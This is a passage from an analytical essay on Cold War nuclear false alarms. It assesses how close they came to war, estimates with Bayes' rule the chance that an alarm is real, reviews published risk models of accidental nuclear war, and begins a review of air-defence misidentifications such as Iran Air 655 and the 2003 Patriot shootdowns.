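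The false alarms of November 1979 and September 1983 are harder to rank. The 1979 alarm looked more like a real attack, but the officer on duty in 1983 had less information to check the alarm against. In either case, a launch would have required several more mistakes by different people, and the dispute is mostly about how likely those people were to make the same mistake together.

### The case that the alarms were not close

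Within two weeks of the November alarm, in the memo that Odom forwarded, Brown told Carter that a "freak incident" had put the American warning procedures under severe stress and that they had worked as designed. Warnings travelled by more than one path, so officers could compare them and correct an error before it cascaded. But Brown was defending his own department, and the memo ended with talking points in case Congress, the press or allies asked questions.

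Hart and Goldwater had less reason to be lenient. They criticised how the Air Force had divided the management of missile warning, and they noted "an air of confusion" after officers had decided the June data were false. They still concluded that the alarms had not come close to causing a nuclear launch, because many more steps, all controlled by senior civilian and military leaders, must follow before a bomber leaves to attack.

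Their figures also show that the early stages filtered out most alarms. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 147 missile display conferences on possible threats to North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Four alarms in that time led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference.

Podvig reaches a similar conclusion about the Soviet alarm of 1983, and calls its danger "somewhat exaggerated". He notes that alarms reached the General Staff's command post fairly regularly. He has found no evidence that officers there were preparing to treat this one as real, and he thinks they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov. Even if they had believed it, the most serious step they could have taken was the preliminary command.

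In 1978, during a visit by a senior Party official, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East demonstrated the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. According to Podvig, every higher command post, including the General Staff's, received a warning of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact. That margin was uncomfortably short, but nobody had begun the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

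Podvig's case is even stronger for 1995. A source on the history of the Soviet forces told him that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they would have assumed it was an accident. If Russian leaders still thought this way in 1995, one unidentified rocket from Norway would have given them very little reason to launch.

In *“On the Brink”—Really?* (2017), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945 and placed them between "not-so-close" and "very distant". He credits the world's survival to the people in charge of the weapons, who with rare exceptions were prudent, rather than to luck. The historian Francis Gavin, who also doubts many of the alarming stories, writes in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear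 war since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

The length of Tertrais's list is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be compiling such a list after a general nuclear war. His judgments of the individual cases matter more, and they show that writers often call an incident a close call without asking what else would have had to happen before a launch.

### Sagan on complex systems

The best-known reply to this optimism is Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some systems produce accidents as a normal result of how they are built. Even minor, well-understood faults can combine in ways the designers did not foresee, and one event follows another too quickly for people to intervene.

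Sagan thought that extra safeguards could cause accidents, since each one adds parts and connections. The June 1980 alarms fit this theory well. The line test was a safety check, and a failed chip turned it into a report of an attack. NORAD then set off the alarm again while looking for the cause.

According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, Sagan also accused defence officials of blaming the alarms on a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape when the underlying problem was bad design. Officials who think this way can replace the part and go on believing the system is foolproof. For example, Brown gave an assurance in November 1979 that such an incident could not recur, but test data was mistaken for real data twice the following March.

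The accusation is less fair for the period after June 1980. Pentagon officials blamed "faulty message design" as well as the chip, and NORAD changed the message format. Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not triggered alert measures, which suggests that the military retained some of the lessons.

It is much harder to tell what the Soviet Union learned. Podvig, who otherwise plays down the danger of these incidents, agrees with Sagan that nuclear command systems seem prone to Perrow's kind of accident. He adds that secrecy keeps one part of the organisation from learning about another's mistakes.

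### What a worse week might have changed

Sagan also argues that the timing of the alarms mattered. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles during one of the NORAD alarms, or if relations had been worse, American officers might have been jumpier and launched the bombers "or worse", in the National Security Archive's summary. A missile test would have been serious because the best evidence against the November alarm was that working sensors showed nothing. The following March, officers had to explain four real missiles launched from the Kuril Islands, even without a false alarm. A similar launch during the November alarm would have given them real missiles to explain then too.

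Such a coincidence was improbable on any given night, since both events last only minutes. But Sagan found that one had happened on the last morning of the Cuban missile crisis. A radar post at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Tampa, Florida. Its operators were running a test tape simulating such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. The expected time of impact passed before anyone found the mistake.

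Both sides can cite this case. SAC had nuclear-armed bombers in the air that day and the superpowers were nearer to war than at any time since, yet a false report of a missile did not start a war. But no officer recognised the error in time. Commanders also had little reason to respond at once to a single missile, which might not have been true of the 200 that appeared in 1979.

Some of the later alarms also came at tense times. The June 1980 alarms came five months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Petrov's came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Podvig argues that Petrov could still judge a surprise attack unlikely because Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war. That expectation protected the Soviet Union from false alarms only while there was no such crisis or war, because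 during one the same officer would have had a reason to believe the warning.

The table leaves out the possibility that the other side reacts to the alert. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and raise their own alert, which American sensors would then detect. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed defence official answered only, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". The two warning systems are not independent because each monitors the other side's forces, so one country could still be raising its alert in response to an alarm that the other has already dismissed.

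This is also the most charitable reading of GAO's remark about an international crisis. Brezhnev did protest after the November alarm, though he seems to have been reacting to newspaper reports. But GAO was investigating computer purchases, and the pages it cites for the remark only describe the computers and list the alarms, with no evidence about Soviet forces or diplomacy. The report is also careless about the incidents. At one point it attributes the March 1980 alert to the Mount Hebo radar, but its own list links that radar to the October 1979 incident. The remark is therefore weak evidence that any of the alarms nearly caused a war.

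### Blair on the missing last check

Blair was more worried about what would happen after officers accepted an alarm. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that the launch-under-attack option of the late 1970s weakened older safeguards, such as confirming that a nuclear attack was in progress or had taken place.

The option to launch on warning changes how the American alarms should rank. A president who launches on warning doesn't wait to see whether any warheads land, which is the only check that a computer can't corrupt. The remaining steps all depend on the sensors and on how officers interpret their readings.

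The president still had to choose the option, and none of these alarms got as far as a request for that decision. Brown and the senators could correctly point this out in reply, but it also limits what we can learn from the record. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, so the last steps were still untested against a convincing false alarm. The 147 conferences on possible threats are good evidence that duty officers can reject ordinary errors, but they provide very little evidence of what a president would do after the officers had failed to reject one.

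The Soviet Union kept the last check for longer. In the early 1980s it began preparing to launch while an attack was under way, but Podvig writes that such a launch still required nuclear explosions to have occurred. The preliminary command may have been easier to obtain than it sounds. Podvig notes that the threshold for sending it was "not prohibitively high" because it was not a launch order.

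By 1995, sending the preliminary command could also have given some launch authority to officers at a reserve post. Russia then had a backup system called Perimeter, which could send launch orders directly to missile silos using special rockets. After the preliminary command, the officers could order a launch if they detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff. Blair was uneasy that so few people, with so much automation, could do this. Podvig found that Soviet officials had discussed a fully automatic version, but that it lacked support and never operated. A false alarm alone could not have met Perimeter's conditions, since it would not have produced nuclear explosions.

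### Judgment, redundancy and luck

Three things can help keep a false alarm from leading to a launch: an officer's judgment, other sensors and procedures that would expose the error, and circumstances that happen to be favourable. The popular story, in which a brave officer trusts his instincts over a computer and saves the world, does not separate them. The distinction matters for safety because a government can build more sensors, write better procedures and, to some extent, train people's judgment, but it cannot count on favourable circumstances.

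The Chatham House report, which the French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas wrote with three others, concludes that the world has been lucky and that individuals, often disobeying protocol, have prevented disaster. Tertrais finds much the same human prudence reassuring, but the report treats it as fragile. Pelopidas has also warned about overconfidence, since officials who credit their own procedures with an outcome that depended on luck will leave the weakness in place.

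One way to separate judgment from luck is to ask whether a different officer would have done the same thing. In November 1979, a different officer almost certainly would have. People at three command posts noticed the inconsistencies, using sensor feeds that engineers had installed partly for this purpose. They used ordinary, competent judgment, and redundancy explains most of the outcome, which did not depend on any one of them.

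It also explains most of what happened in June 1980, although luck played a part because the chip's fault happened to look so implausible. The chip could instead have sent the same steady figure to every post, leaving officers to rely on the sensors alone.

Petrov's case depends more on the individual. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education and that his colleagues, as professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. If he was right, it mattered who was on duty that night, though probably much more for how long his superiors worried than for whether anyone fired a missile. PIR Center is right to question the heroic version, but Petrov may have judged well under great pressure even if he wasn't the last barrier to a launch.

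An incident from the mid-1970s suggests that his independence of mind was not so rare. A technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. According to Podvig, only one division obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored the standard procedure. Officers at many separate posts stopped the error when the procedure did not, so their judgment acted as a kind of redundancy.

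Podvig thinks part of the explanation is that Soviet officers knew their equipment was unreliable and were used to malfunctions. Their distrust gave some protection, but nobody would design a warning system to be distrusted, and the protection weakens as the equipment improves.

No single person can obviously be credited with the safe outcome of the Norwegian rocket alarm. The radar operators did their job by reporting the rocket, and tracking could show that it was flying away from Russia. It also helped that the scientists wanted to study the sky to the north, and that Russia's relations with the United States were far better than in 1983. Chatham House compares this alarm with the 1983 one to see how the security environment affects nuclear decisions. Norway later changed its notification procedures so that the response to a similar launch would depend less on goodwill.

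Redundancy therefore best explains why the American alarms did not lead to a launch, and the Soviet plan to wait for explosions was probably the most important protection in 1983. Luck mattered in all four cases, mainly because the errors happened to be easier to recognise or no other trouble arose. This does not show that only luck prevented a war, but it casts doubt on Brown's assurance, quoted by the National Security Archive, that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action.

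### The records that would settle it

Russian documents could resolve much of what remains in dispute. In 1983 a high-level commission investigated Petrov's alarm and reported to the defence minister. Its report should show what the satellites detected and whether a second satellite confirmed the detection. The log of the General Staff's command post would show when the alarm arrived, what the officers there did before Petrov's call, and whether anyone telephoned Andropov. The written orders for Petrov's post would show whether he broke the rules.

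The most useful record for 1995 would be the log of Kavkaz, the leaders' communications network. If the log shows no activity during the rocket's flight, Yeltsin's story is wrong. Soviet intelligence and readiness reports from November 1979 and June 1980 would show whether anyone in Moscow noticed the American alerts at the time, and therefore whether the chain reaction that reporters asked about was ever a real danger.

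Other incidents may never have become public. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet ones are known, despite the lack of documents. There is some reason for caution, because even in the United States, a much more open country, the false warnings of the Cuban missile crisis stayed almost unknown for many years.

Recordings of the American threat assessment conferences, if any survive, would show how soon and how firmly the officers disbelieved the data. White House telephone logs could date Brzezinski's night call. No document can prove what Carter or Andropov would have done in response to a convincing false alarm. The closest evidence would be records of exercises in which leaders or their stand-ins had a few minutes to respond to a simulated attack. These records would be especially useful if they show how often the players chose to launch and whether anyone asked if the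 warning might be false.

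## Estimating the chance that an alarm is real

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how closely it resembles a real attack, how often the system raises false alarms, and how often attacks happen. American records give a fair idea of the false-alarm rate for a few years around 1980. Nobody has a good figure for the rate of attacks, because no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another.

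### What NORAD counted

Hart and Goldwater reported that in 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences, the lowest level of call, and 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first six months of 1980, the posts held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Some routine conferences did not involve a rocket, because staff also held them when they moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce odd data.

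*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, contains a longer series from NORAD.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
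| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, the posts held 999 conferences on possible threats and six threat assessment conferences.

The series also suggests that Hart and Goldwater were right to count four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and that GAO was wrong to add a fifth on 6 June. NORAD counted only two in all of 1980, which matches the senators' list. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written on the day of the alarm, also reports that officers kept the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference.

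Conferences on possible threats became about six times as frequent between 1977 and 1983. This does not mean the system was getting worse, because, according to Marsh, NORAD was calibrating new, more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had revised the criteria for holding a conference.

The absence of threat assessment conferences after 1980 is just as hard to interpret. The repairs probably helped, but Marsh also writes that NORAD's commander would now probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm a launch. Some alarms that would have led to a conference in 1979 therefore no longer did, and this change in the rules can lower the count even if the computers fail as often as before.

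GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reported that NORAD had worked on the causes of its false warnings but that "the false events have not stopped". *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) states that NORAD has chosen not to release its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. The Soviet sources used by Podvig (2025) describe individual alarms but are not enough to calculate a rate.

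### Bayes' rule

Suppose the officers at the start of a threat assessment conference know only that the system has given a warning. They want to know the chance that an attack is under way, given that warning. Engineers can tell them the chance that the system would give a warning if there were an attack, which is a different probability. A system that never misses an attack can still be wrong almost every time it reports one.

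Bayes' rule connects the two. Let A mean that an attack is under way and W that the system gives a warning, and read the vertical bar as "given". There are two ways to work out the chance that both are true. One can multiply the chance of an attack by the chance that an attack produces a warning, or multiply the chance of a warning by the chance that a warning is real. The results must be equal:

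P(A) × P(W | A) = P(W) × P(A | W)

Dividing both sides by P(W) gives the rule:

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) / P(W)

Warnings come either from attacks or from false alarms, so the bottom of the fraction has two parts:

P(W) = P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | no A) × P(no A)

In words, the chance that a warning is real equals the share of all warnings that come from real attacks.

The four conferences in 18 months were all false alarms, in the sense that no attack was under way, although the one in March 1980 concerned real Soviet missiles. That is about 2.7 false alarms a year. An invented attack rate of once in 1,000 years makes the arithmetic easy. If the system were certain to detect an attack, officers would hold about 2,700 conferences in that time because of false alarms and one because of an attack. The chance that a given conference was due to a real attack would therefore be about 1 in 2,700.

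The assumption of perfect detection has little effect on the estimate. If the system missed one attack in ten, the chance that an alarm is real would be about one in 3,000. The attack rate matters far more, because the estimate changes almost in proportion to it.

The false-alarm rate matters as much. Marsh's full series has six conferences in seven years, or about 0.86 a year. At that rate, the same conference would have about a 1 in 860 chance of being real. A more reliable warning system produces fewer false alarms, but it therefore also gives officers good reason to believe the ones that remain.

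The probability at which officers should act on an alarm depends on what they are about to do. A one-in-2,700 chance that the alarm is real is far too small to justify firing a missile, but it may justify a precaution that officers can reverse. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a current American doctrine for regional missile warning that risks false warnings to gain more time to alert people. That is reasonable if a false warning does little harm.

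### The same alarm in a crisis

Writing Bayes' rule with odds makes the effect of a crisis easier to see. The odds of an attack after a warning equal the odds before the warning, multiplied by how many times more likely the warning is when there is an attack than when there is not.

At 2.7 false conferences a year, an ordinary week has about a 5 per cent chance of one. A real attack would certainly produce a conference, so a conference is about 20 times as likely in a week with an attack as in an ordinary week. A conference therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by about 20, whatever they were before.

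| Chance of an attack that week, before the alarm | Chance that the conference signals a real attack |
|---|---|
| 1 in 520,000 (one attack in 10,000 years) | 1 in 27,000 |
| 1 in 52,000 (one attack in 1,000 years) | 1 in 2,700 |
| 1 in 5,200 (one attack in 100 years) | 1 in 270 |
| 1 in 100 (a serious crisis) | 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 10 (the edge of war) | 7 in 10 |

If a crisis raises the chance of an attack that week to 1 per cent, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 99. The alarm raises them to 20 to 99, or about one chance in six. A faulty chip would produce the same numbers in either week, but a sensible officer who sees them during the crisis should consider an attack hundreds of times more likely.

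This is why false alarms are most dangerous in a crisis. An officer can no longer dismiss an alarm mainly because a surprise attack is so unlikely, even though five out of six alarms are still false.

The calculation assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis, which may be wrong. Both sides would be moving forces and testing equipment, and this activity could trigger more false alarms. If false alarms became three times as frequent, only about one alarm in 16 would be real. Officers would then have better reason to doubt any single alarm, but they would have to judge about three times as many correctly.

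The American rules accounted for a crisis more crudely. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning general evidence about whether an attack was likely. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Blair saw the danger that a tense period and one false sensor report could together convince NORAD that an attack was under way.

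Barrett and colleagues compare strategic intelligence to the starting probability in Bayes' rule, which is generous to NORAD's formula. Bayes' rule uses tension to adjust the odds by a definite amount, and in the example a real attack remains unlikely. NORAD's formula gave tension the same standing as a radar detection, so it could rate the same evidence "high confidence".

According to Blair, NORAD worried that saboteurs might have caused any unexplained sensor failure, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated such a failure as a positive indication of attack. The Russian rules also seem to have loosened in a crisis, when a missile attack signal could go out on radar data alone, though with stricter criteria and longer tracking. Such rules make false alarms more likely during a crisis, when officers have most reason to believe them, but there is a case for them because a real attacker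 might well start by disabling the sensors.

Bayes' rule also applies to checks that find nothing. Suppose working satellites would detect 99 per cent of large attacks. If they detect nothing, the odds of a large attack fall by a factor of about 100, so a one-in-six chance becomes about one in 500. A quick look at the satellite data, like the one that showed the alarm of November 1979 to be false, would therefore be very useful even in a crisis.

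### What a second sensor adds

Now suppose a second sensor confirms the alarm. Assume it would confirm 95 per cent of real attacks, and that if the first alarm is false, it has one chance in 1,000 of making an unrelated error at the same time. Confirmation is then 950 times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm. In the crisis week, it raises the chance that the alarm is real from one in six to more than 99 per cent.

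In ordinary times, confirmation by a second independent sensor raises the chance that an alarm is real only from one in 2,700 to about one in four. A false alarm would still be the more likely explanation if attacks are really as rare as one every 1,000 years.

These results assume that the two sensors' errors are unrelated. The table shows how the results change if some share of false alarms have a common cause that triggers both sensors, with all else unchanged.

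| Share of false alarms that deceive both sensors | Confirmation multiplies the odds by | Chance of a real attack, ordinary week | Chance of a real attack, crisis week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 1 in 4 | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 86 | 1 in 32 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.4 | 1 in 280 | 65% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.9 | 1 in 1,400 | 28% |
| All | 0.95 | 1 in 2,800 | 16% |

If only one false alarm in 100 has a cause that affects both sensors, confirmation by the second sensor loses about nine-tenths of its value. Improving the second sensor cannot make up for this. If one false alarm in ten has such a cause, confirmation can never multiply the odds that an alarm is real by much more than ten, because even an excellent second sensor will confirm those false alarms too.

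The record is too short to determine what share of false alarms a second kind of sensor would also confirm. But real rockets set off the alarms of March 1980 and January 1995, and a second kind of sensor would have confirmed both launches. A share of one in ten therefore seems plausible, even though tracking could later clear such alarms, and one in 1,000 seems optimistic.

### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

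Several researchers have tried to calculate how often a false alarm would lead to a nuclear launch. Their estimates differ enormously, mostly because they disagree about which alarms to count and how leaders would respond to them.

Marsh produced one of the most reassuring figures by assuming that false alarms from the satellites and the radars are independent. The calculation assumed one serious false alarm a year and estimated how often alarms from the two systems would overlap. Marsh set aside three minutes of an ICBM's 30-minute flight for carrying out a launch order, so the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of this is about 0.00005, and a double false alarm should happen about once in 19,500 years. For submarine missiles, with a nine-minute window, the figure was 58,400 years.

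Marsh concluded that the United States would "probably never" launch by accident if it waited for both kinds of sensor to indicate an attack. A president willing to act on only one kind might have to decide whether to launch nearly once a year.

Even a small common-cause problem would make the figure of 19,500 years far too high. If one serious false alarm in 100 affected both kinds of sensor, there would be a double alarm once a century. The result also depends on what counts as a false alarm. The same formula gives more than three overlaps a year if it uses the 255 possible-threat conferences of 1983 instead of one alarm a year. Marsh would reasonably reject that use of the data, because NORAD normally resolved such detections before anyone senior had to make a decision. But some of the alarms left out of a model as routine could have become serious in worse circumstances.

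In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the sequence from a warning to a launch. They found that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real one unless they adopted launch on warning. They thought both superpowers expected to be forced into that policy in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's data, they estimated that under that policy a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

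This 50 per cent estimate is conditional. It takes the launch policy as given and leaves out the chance that a crisis occurs, so it is not the chance of nuclear war, though it is easily misquoted that way. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Crissey and Sennott for counting every possible-threat conference as a false alarm, and for assuming that leaders would automatically retaliate if they could not resolve one in time. The second criticism seems stronger, because an American president had to choose to launch, and NORAD's figures do not show how often a president would.

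The results of models of this kind depend heavily on how much time officers have to resolve an alarm. Barrett and colleagues later assumed that if officers take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm, the chance that it is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where e is about 2.718. Their central value for y was 3.5 minutes. If officers had 20 minutes to decide, as the United States might have against ICBMs, about three alarms in 1,000 would remain unresolved. If they had just over three minutes, as they might against submarine missiles, about 40 per cent would remain unresolved. The formula assumes that an alarm which has lasted ten minutes is no closer to being resolved than a new one, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested this against data. The assumption seems doubtful, because officers get more evidence as predicted impact times pass and more sensors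 report.

### The 2013 model

Barrett and colleagues built the most detailed of these models. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In its main branch, a false alarm must reach the level of a threat assessment conference and then the national leader, who must decide to launch. The model multiplies the rate of alarms by the chance of each later step. They ran it 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from a range of values.

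The main inputs were:

- **False alarms:** NORAD's yearly figures for 1977 to 1983, which the researchers applied to both countries and to the whole period since 1975.
- **Crises:** a most likely rate of one in 50 years, with each crisis lasting between 13 and 30 days.
- **The leader's decision:** a chance of launching that could lie anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent in a crisis, with lower values more likely in quiet times.

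They also included nuclear terrorism that one country might mistake for an attack by the other, but it contributed little.

The median estimate of the annual chance of inadvertent nuclear war was 0.9 per cent, and the mean was about 2 per cent. The 90 per cent range ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent, or from one war in 5,000 years to one in 14. The median fell to 0.3 per cent under the assumption that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis.

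About half the average risk came from crises, although the model's inputs imply that the two countries would spend a long-run average of only about 14 hours a year in one. This agrees with the Bayesian argument but is not independent evidence for it, because the researchers assumed that in a crisis a single unresolved sensor warning could reach the leader, and that the leader would be more willing to launch.

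The weakest inputs are estimates for events that have never happened. To estimate the chance that a leader would launch in response to an alarm, Barrett and colleagues first treated every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then adjusted for past alarms in which the leader did not launch. With no launches in n cases, this method gives an average estimate of 1/(n + 2). For quiet times they counted one case, the Norwegian rocket, which gave an average chance of one in three.

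Yeltsin probably did not use the Cheget while the rocket was in the air. If he never had to consider a launch, the number of cases falls to zero and the estimate rises from one in three to one in two, even though a frightening incident has been removed from the record.

A similar effect weakens the link between false alarms and estimated risk. A rough reconstruction of the quiet-time branch starts with about 1.7 threat assessment conferences a year across the two countries, or 63 over 37 years. If none of them reached a leader, the same formula gives each new one a 1 in 65 chance of reaching one. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and then by one in three gives about 0.9 per cent a year. But halving the number of false alarms would also nearly double the estimated chance that each one reaches a leader, so the result would hardly change. Barrett and colleagues noticed that their estimates did not fall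 in proportion to the false-alarm rate. The quiet-time figure depends much more on how long the system has run without a disaster than on the number of conferences.

The model also simplifies how the warning systems work. Barrett and colleagues say that a threat assessment conference follows when a second sensor system supports the first. At least three of the four cases in 1979 and 1980 had no such support, so the model probably treats those alarms as more convincing than they were. Barrett and colleagues also assumed that the Russian system worked much like the American one. The Soviet plan to wait for nuclear explosions would remove a good part of the Russian risk, if Russian leaders still followed it.

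The researchers also thought the fault tree might underestimate the total because it leaves out many possible failures. They advised readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any particular number.

### Can other estimates or history settle it?

Some other estimates are close to 1 per cent a year. Barrett and colleagues cite the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate that deterrence between the United States and Russia would fail from all causes at about that rate. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2018) used Bayes' rule and other statistical reasoning to look back over 66 years, and put the expected probability of nuclear war in that period above 50 per cent, or slightly more than 1 per cent a year if the risk was the same each year. Lundgren's estimate includes crises leading directly to nuclear war and conventional wars escalating to it, as well as accidents and false alarms.

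The agreement is weaker than it looks. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate, an important input, from Hellman, so the two estimates are not fully independent. They also measure different risks, one from false alarms alone and the other from all causes. If the first were 0.9 per cent a year, the second should be noticeably higher.

In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman argues that the risk-assessment methods engineers use for nuclear power and spaceflight could help find overlooked paths to nuclear war, but that a thorough study of deterrence would need much more research. RAND found that the United States does not appear to have a method it uses consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent war.

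The absence of an inadvertent nuclear war rules out only the highest estimates of the yearly risk. Barrett and colleagues calculated that if the risk had been above 8 per cent a year, the chance of going 37 years without such a war would have been less than 5 per cent. Extending the period to 2026 lowers that limit from 8 per cent to just under 6 per cent. Yearly risks of 5 per cent and 0.02 per cent are both consistent with this record, although the first is 250 times the second.

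## Deciding how far to rely on human operators

In all the best-known nuclear false alarms, officers eventually rejected the warning. These cases cannot show how often officers get it wrong, because a mistake might have started a war. Air defence provides cases in which operators were wrong. Its crews also watch automated displays and have minutes or less to decide whether an attack is real, but a mistake usually destroys a single aircraft. Investigators have studied several such mistakes closely.

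### Iran Air flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that can track many aircraft at once. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's memories. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily past 12,000 feet at about 380 knots, inside its assigned air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. But the captain, Will Rogers, was told that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and speeding up.

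The F-14 identification came from one stray reading. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, and the Vincennes had a separate device for sending these queries. Its operator left it pointed at Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airport, for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had departed. The device picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator attached that code to the airliner, though the main computer never did.

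Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of it fighting Iranian gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that gear was falling over in the control room. An officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. He let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had planned to shoot. In the last half minute before the decision, a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed this on without looking at the altitude on the console in front of him.

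Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what he already believes. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers a different explanation. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers, and the computer kept one and reassigned the other to a US Navy jet far away. When Rogers asked about the airliner's old number, he got an accurate answer about the jet. The tapes partly support this explanation. They show the old number on a distant aircraft flying at 448 knots, and the crew reported the airliner's speed as 445. But the petty officer kept reporting a descent after the old number had dropped out of the system, so the mix-up probably doesn't explain everything.

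The inquiry found no culpable conduct and said Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Its reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report that the plane was descending might have been pivotal, and issued a letter of censure to the air-threat adviser. Admiral Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that the report had been decisive and had the letter withdrawn.

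*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) overstates the case when it says the crew rejected a correct identification by the computer, because Crowe noted that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Aegis did have the right altitude and code, however. Human judgment added the error, and the inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone.

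### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March, and both crew members died. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The Tornado did not answer the battery's transponder query, probably because its transponder had lost power without warning the crew.

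The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their Army training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the airspace. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry found no negligence.

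The second case, on 2 April, followed an attempt to give people more control. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a memoir by an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the system since the 1970s. Hawley explains that after the Tornado was lost, units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

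Two batteries had reported the same false missile, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC News story on the military investigation. Their agreement probably made the report more convincing, but both batteries used the same kind of radar and software. The investigation also found that soldiers had violated launch procedures. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

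The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed to the low base rate of enemy missiles. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a campaign in which allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The batteries also shot down two allied aircraft by mistake, which is about one for every 20,000 sorties but 18 per cent of their 11 engagements. The Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic procedures would suit a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

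### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, then waited for retaliation. A few hours later, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from the city's main airport, killing all 176 people on board.

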